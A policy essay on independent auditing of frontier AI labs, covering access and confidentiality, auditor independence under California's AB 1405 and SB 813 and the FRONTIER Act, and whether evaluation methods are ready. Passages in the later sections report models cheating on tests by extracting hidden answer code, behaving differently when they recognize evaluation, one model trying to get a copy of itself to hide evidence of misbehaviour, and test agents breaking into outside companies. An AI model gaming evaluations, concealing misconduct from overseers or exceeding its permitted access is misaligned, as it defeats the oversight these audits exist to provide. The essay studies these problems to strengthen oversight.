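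Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried a technical safeguard, using software from OpenMined that runs evaluations inside a protected part of a computer chip to hide each side's secrets from the other. So far they have used it only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

Reviewers also have secrets to protect. If Larkfield can see their test questions, it could train the model to pass them without making it any safer. On-site review protects the lab's secrets, but the lab may be able to watch what the reviewers type and which files they open. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments where the lab can't observe or influence the tests, and a promise from labs not to keep the questions or train on them without permission.

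Confidentiality terms should protect a company's secrets rather than its reputation. Larkfield has a good reason to stop reviewers from publishing how its filters work or how to get past them, but no comparable reason to stop them from publishing that attackers succeeded one time in five. If an agreement required Larkfield's approval for every public statement, the company could block embarrassing findings as if they were trade secrets.

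Some secrets may still be too sensitive to share, in which case the reviewer should reach a more limited conclusion and explain why. If a lab refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable inference, as they would in other kinds of audit. They also propose independent mediators to settle disputes quickly. Otherwise, Larkfield could argue about one document until the model was already on sale.

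### The FRONTIER Act's two access clauses

The FRONTIER Act has separate access clauses for compliance auditors and for the IVOs that would assess the largest labs. Both would require the lab to give timely access to records, staff, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for the work.

The same words could give an IVO much more access than a compliance auditor, because their jobs are different. Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to test its filters but not to study the model's internals. A compliance auditor needs the test records, and Larkfield could plausibly refuse access to the internals. An IVO has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, so it could argue that it needs the internals to find out whether the model was hiding a dangerous ability. Neither clause mentions internals or versions without safeguards, so a determined lab could dispute both requests.

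The clauses also treat secrecy differently. As in Illinois, Larkfield could make a compliance auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying in order to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The bill doesn't require these restrictions to be reasonable or narrow. An auditor who had to compare hundreds of test records from memory could easily miss a discrepancy.

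Restrictions on an IVO would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored". A ban on taking weights out of the building would probably pass, but a ban on all notes might not. The IVO clause mentions only trade secrets and confidential business information as grounds for restrictions, which seems too few. Larkfield might have security reasons to limit who reads a successful attack on its filters, but it would have to argue that the attack was confidential business information. Congress could add security as a ground and keep the requirement that restrictions be narrow.

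The bigger difference is what happens after a refusal. If Larkfield refused to let its IVO run the model without filters, the IVO would have to describe any material limit in its report to the Commerce Department, so officials would know that a favourable conclusion rested on incomplete evidence. The IVO could also refer an unlawful refusal to the attorney general.

A compliance auditor would have to describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to report what Larkfield withheld. A good auditor might do so anyway, because the bill requires auditors to follow generally accepted practices, but a weaker one could list the documents it saw and leave readers to guess what was missing. Congress could prevent this by requiring auditors to report limits, as the IVO must.

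## Who should choose, pay and license the reviewers?

Deep access doesn't help much if the reviewer risks losing its client by reporting what it finds. Suppose Larkfield hires a firm called Holloway, which reports that the filters stop 80 percent of attempts, not the 97 percent that Larkfield claims. Under both Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield could hire a different firm the next year, and Holloway's managers know this before they write the report.

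Reviewers can depend on labs for access as well as money. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs keep working with them, CalMatters reports. METR takes no payment from labs, though it has accepted free use of their models, so much of the pressure on it must come from its need for access. Paying reviewers from public funds wouldn't remove that pressure if labs still decided who got access.

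A lab that chooses its own reviewer can get a lenient review without asking for a false report. Larkfield could ask three firms how they would test its filters and hire the one with the gentlest method. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, compares this to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis. She told Jefferson Public Radio that bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

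Reviewers also have reputations to protect, since a lab gains little from a report that nobody believes. But concern for reputation is best at keeping reviewers honest when readers can find out that a report was wrong. A reviewer who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 20 will probably look right for years. The market is also tiny, so a reviewer may depend heavily on each client. An accounting firm with 500 equal clients loses 0.2 percent of its income when one leaves, while Holloway loses half if it has only two.

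### California's two laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a higher tier of state-recognized reviewers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state couldn't expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law obliges a lab to be audited, despite that headline, so Larkfield can still assess itself.

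#### Registration under AB 1405

From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check of whether Larkfield followed its framework would presumably count, because SB 53 requires the company to follow it. A test of whether its model can help make a biological weapon might not count. The law could therefore exclude much of the work that outside evaluators do today.

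Registration is mostly paperwork. Holloway would submit its contact details, certifications, the laws under which it audits, a description of up to 500 words, and a procedure naming the standards it applies. It wouldn't have to pass an examination, and the agency must tell the public that registration is not an endorsement. But the agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem.

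The rules on independence are stricter:

- An auditor can't have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count by itself.
- An auditor can't review its own work. If Holloway designed Larkfield's filters, it can't audit them, however long ago it did the work.
- An auditor can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the lab in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
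- Individuals can't seek, negotiate or accept a job with the lab while they are taking part in the audit.

Suppose an engineer who ran Larkfield's security leaves in March 2029 and joins Holloway. She can't audit that security until March 2030. After that she apparently can, even if much of it is still her own work, unless the agency treats that work as Holloway's or decides that her history impairs Holloway's independence.

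Legislators weakened the rule against auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. Earlier drafts barred this for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars it only until the audit ends. Holloway's lead auditor could sign a favourable report on Friday and ask Larkfield for a job on Monday. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

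Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must cover the audit's scope and results, suggested remedies, and whether the lab followed its internal safety standards. It must also describe any material gaps in access or evidence, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't expressly require of compliance auditors. But the auditor only has to give the report to the audited company. If Larkfield voluntarily commissioned an audit and failed it, the law wouldn't require anyone to publish the result or send it to the state.

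#### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 lets the agency designate some auditors as IVOs. An IVO must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable ways to measure them, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge a lab market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

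The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but it doesn't have to tell them what it found at any lab.

Designation is voluntary for reviewers, and SB 813 expressly doesn't require labs to hire an IVO. In the early drafts, the main reason to hire one was protection from lawsuits. If Larkfield's model damaged a hospital's computers and the hospital sued, the first version would have made certification of the model a defence to liability. A later version would have presumed that Larkfield had taken reasonable care unless the hospital proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

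This change was probably wise. If a certificate could defeat a $500 million claim, Larkfield would have a very strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. But the change also leaves careless labs with little reason to hire an IVO. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear, and courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The provision mentions only that an audit took place, not that the lab passed it, but the hospital's lawyers would surely ask for the findings.

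#### The accelerated dates

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued nine days after the two laws, moved some of their deadlines forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Step | Date in the law | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| The agency publishes IVO application rules and criteria | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
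| The agency completes key work on the auditor registry | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
| Unregistered people can no longer do covered audits | January 1, 2029 | No change |

Even if the registry opens on time, Larkfield could therefore hire an unregistered auditor throughout 2028. Other companies may also use the registry before frontier labs do. Newsom also signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

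The order also led to the November recommendations, which raised a question that the two laws leave to the lab: who picks the reviewer?

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on that question comes from pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants had to be audited every year, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The state regulator certified the auditors and could disqualify those who filed false reports. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement on 473 plants and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

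They left about half the plants under the old system. For the others, they made these changes over two years:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent engineers from technical colleges to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, known as back-checks.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

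Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the economists took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the difference can't come only from honest firms ending up in one group. Plants under the new rules also reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the improvement at the dirtiest plants.

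#### What carries over to AI

The most useful finding for AI is the one about firms that worked under both systems. It suggests that choosing honest reviewers, or certifying them, isn't enough if the company under review can replace them. Gujarat had certification before the experiment, much as California will have registration.

Back-checks would also work for some AI reviews. If Holloway reported that Larkfield's filters stopped 96 percent of attempts, just above the 95 percent mark, a second team could repeat a random part of the test. Holloway would have to consider that possibility before counting doubtful cases in Larkfield's favour. Siegel-Singh similarly suggests that evaluators share their work so that other evaluators can judge its quality.

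Other parts of the experiment apply less well to a handful of labs. With hundreds of plants, an auditor who angered one manager could expect to be sent somewhere else next. If four labs share three reviewers, Holloway will soon be reviewing Larkfield again however the draw goes, and Holloway's staff may want to work at Larkfield one day. Assignment would still stop Larkfield from dropping Holloway, but Holloway could still have reasons to stay on good terms with Larkfield.

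A fully random draw could also send a team of biologists to examine a lab whose main danger is cyberattacks. The public body would have to draw only from reviewers with the right skills and no conflicts of interest, and for some risks only one may qualify. A flat fee would also be harder to set, because reviewing one lab may take a few weeks while another may need a permanent team.

A more basic difference is that pollution can be measured directly. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but nobody can check in the same way whether the chance of an engineered disease is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20. A second reviewer could examine the reasoning behind an estimate, but disagreement wouldn't show that the first reviewer had been dishonest. Bonuses for accuracy would be especially hard to apply to such estimates.

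The factories also had a reason to act on bad readings, because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure. Larkfield could fail its assessment under the FRONTIER Act without owing a fine, so more truthful reports might change less there than they did in Gujarat. And since the economists introduced their changes together, the experiment can't show how much assignment would achieve without central payment or back-checks.

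### Financial auditors and online platforms

Companies listed on US stock exchanges still choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, giving independent board members the job of hiring the auditor, and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms.

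The board's inspections still find problems. In 46 percent of the audits reviewed in 2023, its staff found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts weren't necessarily wrong, and the inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits. But the finding suggests that conflict rules and licences aren't enough without regular checks of the work. AB 1405 instead relies on people to report misconduct. The agency can investigate complaints but has no duty to inspect audits.

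The audit firm KPMG also tried to cheat its inspectors. It hired staff from the oversight board and used leaked information about which of its audits the inspectors planned to examine, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. Inspectors who back-check AI reviewers would likewise need to keep secret which reviews they plan to examine, and a waiting period before they could join the firms they inspect would help.

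The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is a closer parallel because its audits cover duties that are hard to measure, such as reducing risks to elections and children. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the 12 months before it, must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. California's laws have neither the waiting period after the audit nor the ten-year limit.

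The first reports came out in late 2024, and auditors found breaches at several platforms even though the platforms were paying them. But where the Act's terms were vague, auditors often relied on benchmarks the platform had supplied, and some gave no conclusion on matters that the European Commission was already investigating. The public probably needed an opinion on those matters most. Most platforms hired large accounting or consulting firms, which had little experience of judging such questions.

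### Four ways to arrange it

Consider what could happen to Holloway after it reports the 80 percent figure.

| Arrangement | Who chooses Holloway | Who pays | What Holloway risks by being strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict rules with lab choice (Illinois; AB 1405) | Larkfield | Larkfield | Losing the client |
| Government licensing with lab choice (FRONTIER Act assessments) | Larkfield, from a licensed list | Larkfield | Losing the client, though leniency could cost it the licence |
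| Public assignment and pooled funding (FAS) | A public clearinghouse | A fund that labs pay into | Pressure on the clearinghouse |
| Review by government staff | An agency | Taxpayers, or fees on labs | Pressure from political superiors |

#### Conflict rules

Conflict rules cost little and are worth having under any of the four arrangements. They can prevent Holloway from owning shares in Larkfield or reviewing filters that Holloway itself designed. But they allow any audit fee that is reasonable and doesn't depend on the result, so Larkfield can pay Holloway in full for a harsh report and then never hire it again.

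Longer contracts would slightly reduce the pressure on reviewers without creating a new public body. If Larkfield had to hire its reviewer for five years and could dismiss it only with an official's consent, Holloway would have less to fear in the first year. Holloway would be thinking about renewal by the fifth year, so the law could also forbid renewal, but even then Larkfield would still pick the reviewer.

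#### Licensing

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Commerce Department would examine each prospective IVO much more closely than California examines a registered auditor. The department could license an applicant only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan for assessing labs was adequate. IVOs would have to report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leaders for independence.

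The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out not to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless the IVO had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the lab failed to carry out. Holloway would therefore risk its licence by staying silent about the weak filters.

This is a clever incentive, but it works slowly. Larkfield decides each year whether to keep Holloway, while the department may never find out that Holloway passed an unsafe model. The department would also find it hard to revoke a licence when there are few IVOs. After prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen over Enron, the firm collapsed and left four large accounting firms to audit nearly all of the biggest US companies. If the department revoked one of two licences, the remaining IVO would have every very large lab as a client, and officials would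 be even more reluctant to revoke its licence.

The department would also have to decide what independence from the industry means for an organization that earns all its fees there. A strict definition could exclude almost every qualified applicant, and a loose one would add little to the conflict rules. Compliance auditors under the same bill wouldn't need a licence, so Holloway could still audit a lab like Brackwater after losing its IVO licence.

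#### Assignment and pooled funding

California's advisers recommended only that the state "consider" having officials assign the evaluations. They also suggested a surcharge on the fees labs pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, so the surcharge wouldn't change who pays the reviewer. If officials assigned the evaluations but nothing else changed, Holloway would still bill Larkfield, though Larkfield couldn't choose another firm.

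*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards, help new firms enter the market and assign audits as a neutral intermediary. Labs would pay for the system through an opt-in fee. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooling money to pay evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

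The plan's weakness is that the fee is opt-in. If Larkfield disliked the first auditor the clearinghouse sent, it could stop paying and go back to hiring its own. The labs most willing to join would probably be those with the least to hide. A law that made review compulsory could make the fee compulsory too, and the fee needn't be large. Larkfield spends about $10 billion a year on AI, and 0.05 percent of that is $5 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate a year of high-assurance auditing would cost.

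Assigning reviewers to labs shifts the pressure from the reviewer to whoever makes the assignment. An official could send a lenient firm to a favoured lab and a hostile one to its competitor. Drawing lots in public among the reviewers qualified for each job would make this harder. Larkfield should be able to object that a reviewer has a conflict of interest, as labs can when the European Commission appoints experts, but it shouldn't have a veto.

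Labs can fairly object that they know which reviewers understand their systems, and that an assigned one might waste months learning them. The clearinghouse could let a team stay for several years before the next draw, which would preserve its knowledge without letting the lab decide whether it stays. Of the arrangements that use private reviewers, this one best limits the leverage a lab gets from paying the fee and from controlling access, which METR depends on, as long as the law also obliges the lab to admit whoever is assigned.

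#### Government staff

An inspector on a public salary doesn't depend on the lab under inspection for business. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, moves them after several years so that they don't become too close to the operator, and recovers most of its budget from fees on the industry. A government could use the same arrangement to station public employees at the four or five largest AI labs.

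Governments often struggle to hire enough experts, though, and may then hand the work back to industry. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft, which the FAS memo cites as an example of independent testing and certification. It did so for Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. A law that made officials responsible for reviewing AI labs without giving them enough staff could also leave much of the work to industry.

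Political control is the other danger, and the trouble at CAISSI shows that it isn't only theoretical. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which is partly why they prefer private auditors under public oversight. But their clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a determined president might find its accreditation decisions as easy to influence as an inspector's report. Private reviewers could at least speak publicly about the pressure, if their contracts allowed it.

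Government staff may be most useful for checking the private reviewers. A team that repeated part of one audit in ten could give every reviewer a reason to be careful, and it would need far fewer people than a team that did all the audits.

### Could licensing give control to the industry?

Whoever writes the licensing criteria decides which organizations can scrutinize labs. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to set minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards for audits, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has the Government Operations Agency write the criteria and requires it to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

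Those engineers know how labs can hide a weakness, so excluding them would be a mistake, but they could favour tests that their employers already pass. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both California laws, and *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes the state as largely aligned with the labs it regulates. The governor boasts in his order that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, which gives officials an economic reason to keep those companies happy.

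The labs' endorsement alone doesn't prove that they control the process. Anthropic has also backed a Massachusetts Senate bill that would require independent evaluations of models every four months, while OpenAI has supported a narrower version. A lab might support licensing because it wants better reviews, expects to influence the criteria, or can afford the cost more easily than a smaller competitor. The criteria will be better evidence than any endorsement, but the agency doesn't have to publish them until May.

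Licensing could also limit the market to a few large firms. If the agency required expensive insurance, a long record of formal audits and a large compliance department, an accounting firm with little knowledge of frontier models might qualify more easily than METR. SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, which would save time but might favour the firms that already use them. With few competitors, those firms could raise their prices, and the agency could find it almost impossible to suspend one.

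In a joint letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators have asked for a different kind of standard. The signatories include a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The letter calls for editorial control, disclosure of conflicts, and equal access for several groups. These standards would protect a reviewer's freedom to criticize, which neither California law fully protects. AB 1405, for example, requires an auditor to use independent judgment but doesn't give it a right to publish. Equal access would also make it harder for Larkfield to replace Holloway quietly, because a second group that had tested Larkfield's filters on the same terms might have the same result.

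Evaluators have an interest in the rules because requiring several reviews would bring them more work. A standard written mainly by existing groups could also exclude newcomers with better methods. Outside experts could help the licensing body judge such applicants, and the FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences. The bill would also let an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist organization bound by the same rules on conflicts and confidentiality. Five virologists could then test Larkfield's model for a licensed IVO without setting up an audit firm.

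## Are the methods and the reviewers ready for a legal mandate?

An honest reviewer with full access can still reach the wrong answer if the tests are poor. Someone who wants lawmakers to wait could argue that tests of frontier models often fail to predict how the models behave elsewhere, that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, and that few people are qualified to do the work. They could add that a law passed now could keep requiring labs to pass weak tests after better ones exist, and that the public might trust an official certificate that means little.

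This argument is strong against some parts of a mandate and weak against others. A reviewer can already find out whether Larkfield's managers approved a launch before seeing the test results, but would have a much harder time finding out how much work the model could do without human help.

### One model, three measurements

In June 2026 METR tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do software work. METR uses the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds in about half its attempts at tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours, however quickly the model works.

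GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column shows what would happen if a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours.

| How the tester treats cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent confidence interval | Extra safeguards? |
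|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure, which is METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable | Yes |

OpenAI's duties would depend on a scoring rule, even though the model and its answers were the same each time.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly four times, cheats four times and fails twice. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the tester discards those attempts, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. Since the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, the first method suggests a horizon below 20 hours and the other two suggest one above it.

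Legislators could write METR's usual method into the law, but that wouldn't settle the matter, because the interval of 5 to 40 hours includes 24. Part of the trouble is that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The right method is also debatable. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model could complete a research project shouldn't give it credit for stealing the answer, but one who worries about hacking might see the theft as evidence of skill.

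METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged, from other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. So experts can reach a reasonable conclusion without a reliable number, but a court would struggle to enforce a number that experts don't trust.

### Models that recognize a test

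During the same evaluation, METR saw the model reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

In an experiment published in August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed whom the models believed they were talking to. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models answered more cautiously when they thought the user worked for an AI lab. The effects were small on average. But newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning traces that they have recognized the user, as older ones sometimes did. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the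 field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

Even a small effect could matter for a safety test. Suppose Larkfield's model gives dangerous help in 2 percent of attempts when the prompts look like a tester's and in 4 percent when they look like a customer's. The reviewer would report half the real failure rate, even with no mistake in the procedure.

A good result can also become harder to interpret as models improve. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught such obvious cases. If a future model showed far fewer of them, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A reviewer would need deep access to the lab's internal systems to tell whether the model was misbehaving less or hiding it better,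 and an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide that access.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants reviewers to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that such sampling can't reveal a new problem before it happens. Both are probably right, which is a reason to test models before release and keep sampling their behavior afterwards.

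Tests still provide useful evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of long-term goals beyond the task at hand. He also said it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about how models behave in other settings. A law that relied on such tests would need to account for both points.

### When the test itself causes harm

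OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, explain that a contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield also mention a more recent incident at Meta.

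A mandate could increase this danger, because more organizations would run powerful models in risky tests, and many of them have fewer security staff than a lab. The mandate should therefore give reviewers their own safety duties. Before Holloway starts a cyberattack test on Larkfield's model, someone who didn't build the test environment should confirm that it has no route to the outside world. Holloway should watch the test, be able to stop it at once, and read the logs soon afterwards. If something escapes, both Holloway and Larkfield should have to tell officials and any victims, because otherwise each might assume that the other had done it. They should also agree in advance who pays for the damage.

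Harder tests bring other risks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, on a request for a cybersecurity test that uses serious, unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A reviewer that bought 20 of them would have to guard up to $2 million worth of material that a criminal could use.

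Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organization Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should begin during training, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage then or during internal tests. No test environment is certain to contain a model much smarter than the people who built it. But the Anthropic breaches had a more ordinary cause, which a competent security inspection could plausibly have found.

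### How many reviewers would a mandate need?

No reliable count of qualified reviewers exists. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organizations worldwide. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Vals AI has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But Vals AI mainly measures how well models perform tasks in particular industries, so few of its staff may be able to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

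The number of labs is easier to estimate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 published policies in 2025, which suggests roughly 12 labs. There are no good figures for how many models they release or how many people a review takes, so the following calculation assumes four releases per lab each year and five people per team. It also uses the EU code's four main risks and its 20 business days for most evaluations.

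- Twelve labs with four releases each would need 48 sets of tests a year.
- With four risks to test each time, that makes 192 evaluations, or 3,840 days of work for a team.
- If a team works 220 days a year without gaps, about 17 teams could do it, or nearly 90 people.

Yearly audits of whole companies would require more people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. If each lab's development team had 20 roles and each audit team could handle two labs a year, the audits would need another 120 people. The total would be a little over 200, which is at least four times the size of METR. Different assumptions could easily double or halve that total. Labs also tend to release models close together, so reviewers might have far too much work in one month and too little in the next.

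A few dozen organizations might already employ 200 people between them, but those people may not have the right skills or be able to work on the lab that needs them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise has probably crossed paths with the labs' staff during their career. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would therefore shrink the supply of qualified reviewers.

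Money seems less of an obstacle. At roughly $1 million for a moderate-assurance audit, auditing 12 labs would cost about $12 million a year, a small sum for the industry that would have to pay it. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The cost of audits could rise, because difficult tests use more and more computing power.

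### Would waiting fix the tests?

Labs cause some of the weakness in today's testing by giving evaluators too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. SecureBio got four and had to cut back its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

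Axios reports that reviewers also share slow connections to the model and quickly reach usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short deadlines and limited access to the voluntary system, in which evaluators have to keep the labs' goodwill. A law could have given SecureBio another 16 days, which better science would not have done. The best reply to the case for waiting is probably that the voluntary system itself helps keep the tests weak.

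Many of the other checks need little new science. An auditor can ask who is able to copy Larkfield's weights, whether its test environments have internet connections, and whether anyone read last month's alerts. Freedman and Hadfield point out that cybersecurity firms and large audit firms already have much of the expertise. They expect mandatory review to create a market that attracts more engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Both have a stake in the idea, since Freedman's organization helped draft the FRONTIER Act and Hadfield advised California on its recommendations.

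These audits depend on staff who feel free to talk. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can achieve as little as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and told CNBC that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A mandate should protect employees who answer a reviewer's questions.

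#### The New York City precedent

New York City's experience weakens the claim that a mandate will create good reviewers. A 2021 law there requires independent bias audits of AI hiring tools. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 17 practitioners and experts and could find only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. They concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a strong auditing industry that made hiring fairer. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the state comptroller later found that the city did little to look for violations and reviewed the audits inadequately.

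This shows that requiring audits by law doesn't guarantee good ones. But waiting for better tests wouldn't have helped much in New York, where the main problems were narrow coverage and weak enforcement. Frontier labs are also much easier to identify than employers that use hiring software, so an agency with a list of a dozen companies would soon notice if one hadn't filed its report.

Governments can also increase the supply of reviewers before the duties begin. The European think tank interface recommends grants, competitions and larger government testing teams. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on LessWrong, argues that lawmakers should first create the duty to assess whether safeguards are adequate and let officials write the criteria afterwards. Officials have little reason to write criteria, and firms have little reason to train staff, if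 they don't expect a duty. But the duty could take effect before the criteria are ready, so the law would need to set a deadline for them.

Waiting also carries a risk that is hard to estimate. Wiblin thinks that AI systems might do essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as summer 2027, and that governments have at most nine months to prepare. His forecast could be badly wrong. But if the models keep improving faster than the tests, waiting until the tests are ready might mean waiting indefinitely.

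### "Trust but verify"

In their Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and her co-authors defend a middle course, "trust but verify", a phrase they take from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the governor's working group. The state trusts labs to design their own safety practices, because labs have much of the expertise, but it makes them disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check the labs' claims. Ziosi and her co-authors hope that the evidence will ease the dilemma between acting too early and too late.

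The approach avoids writing today's tests into law. As California has applied it so far, though, it relies much more on trust than on verification, because SB 53 doesn't require outside review. The Carnegie paper accepts that SB 53 shouldn't be the final law on the subject, and calls for California to strengthen its supply of evaluators and collect more information about serious incidents. One author works for Transluce, which would gain from more demand for evaluation, and another has since joined Anthropic.

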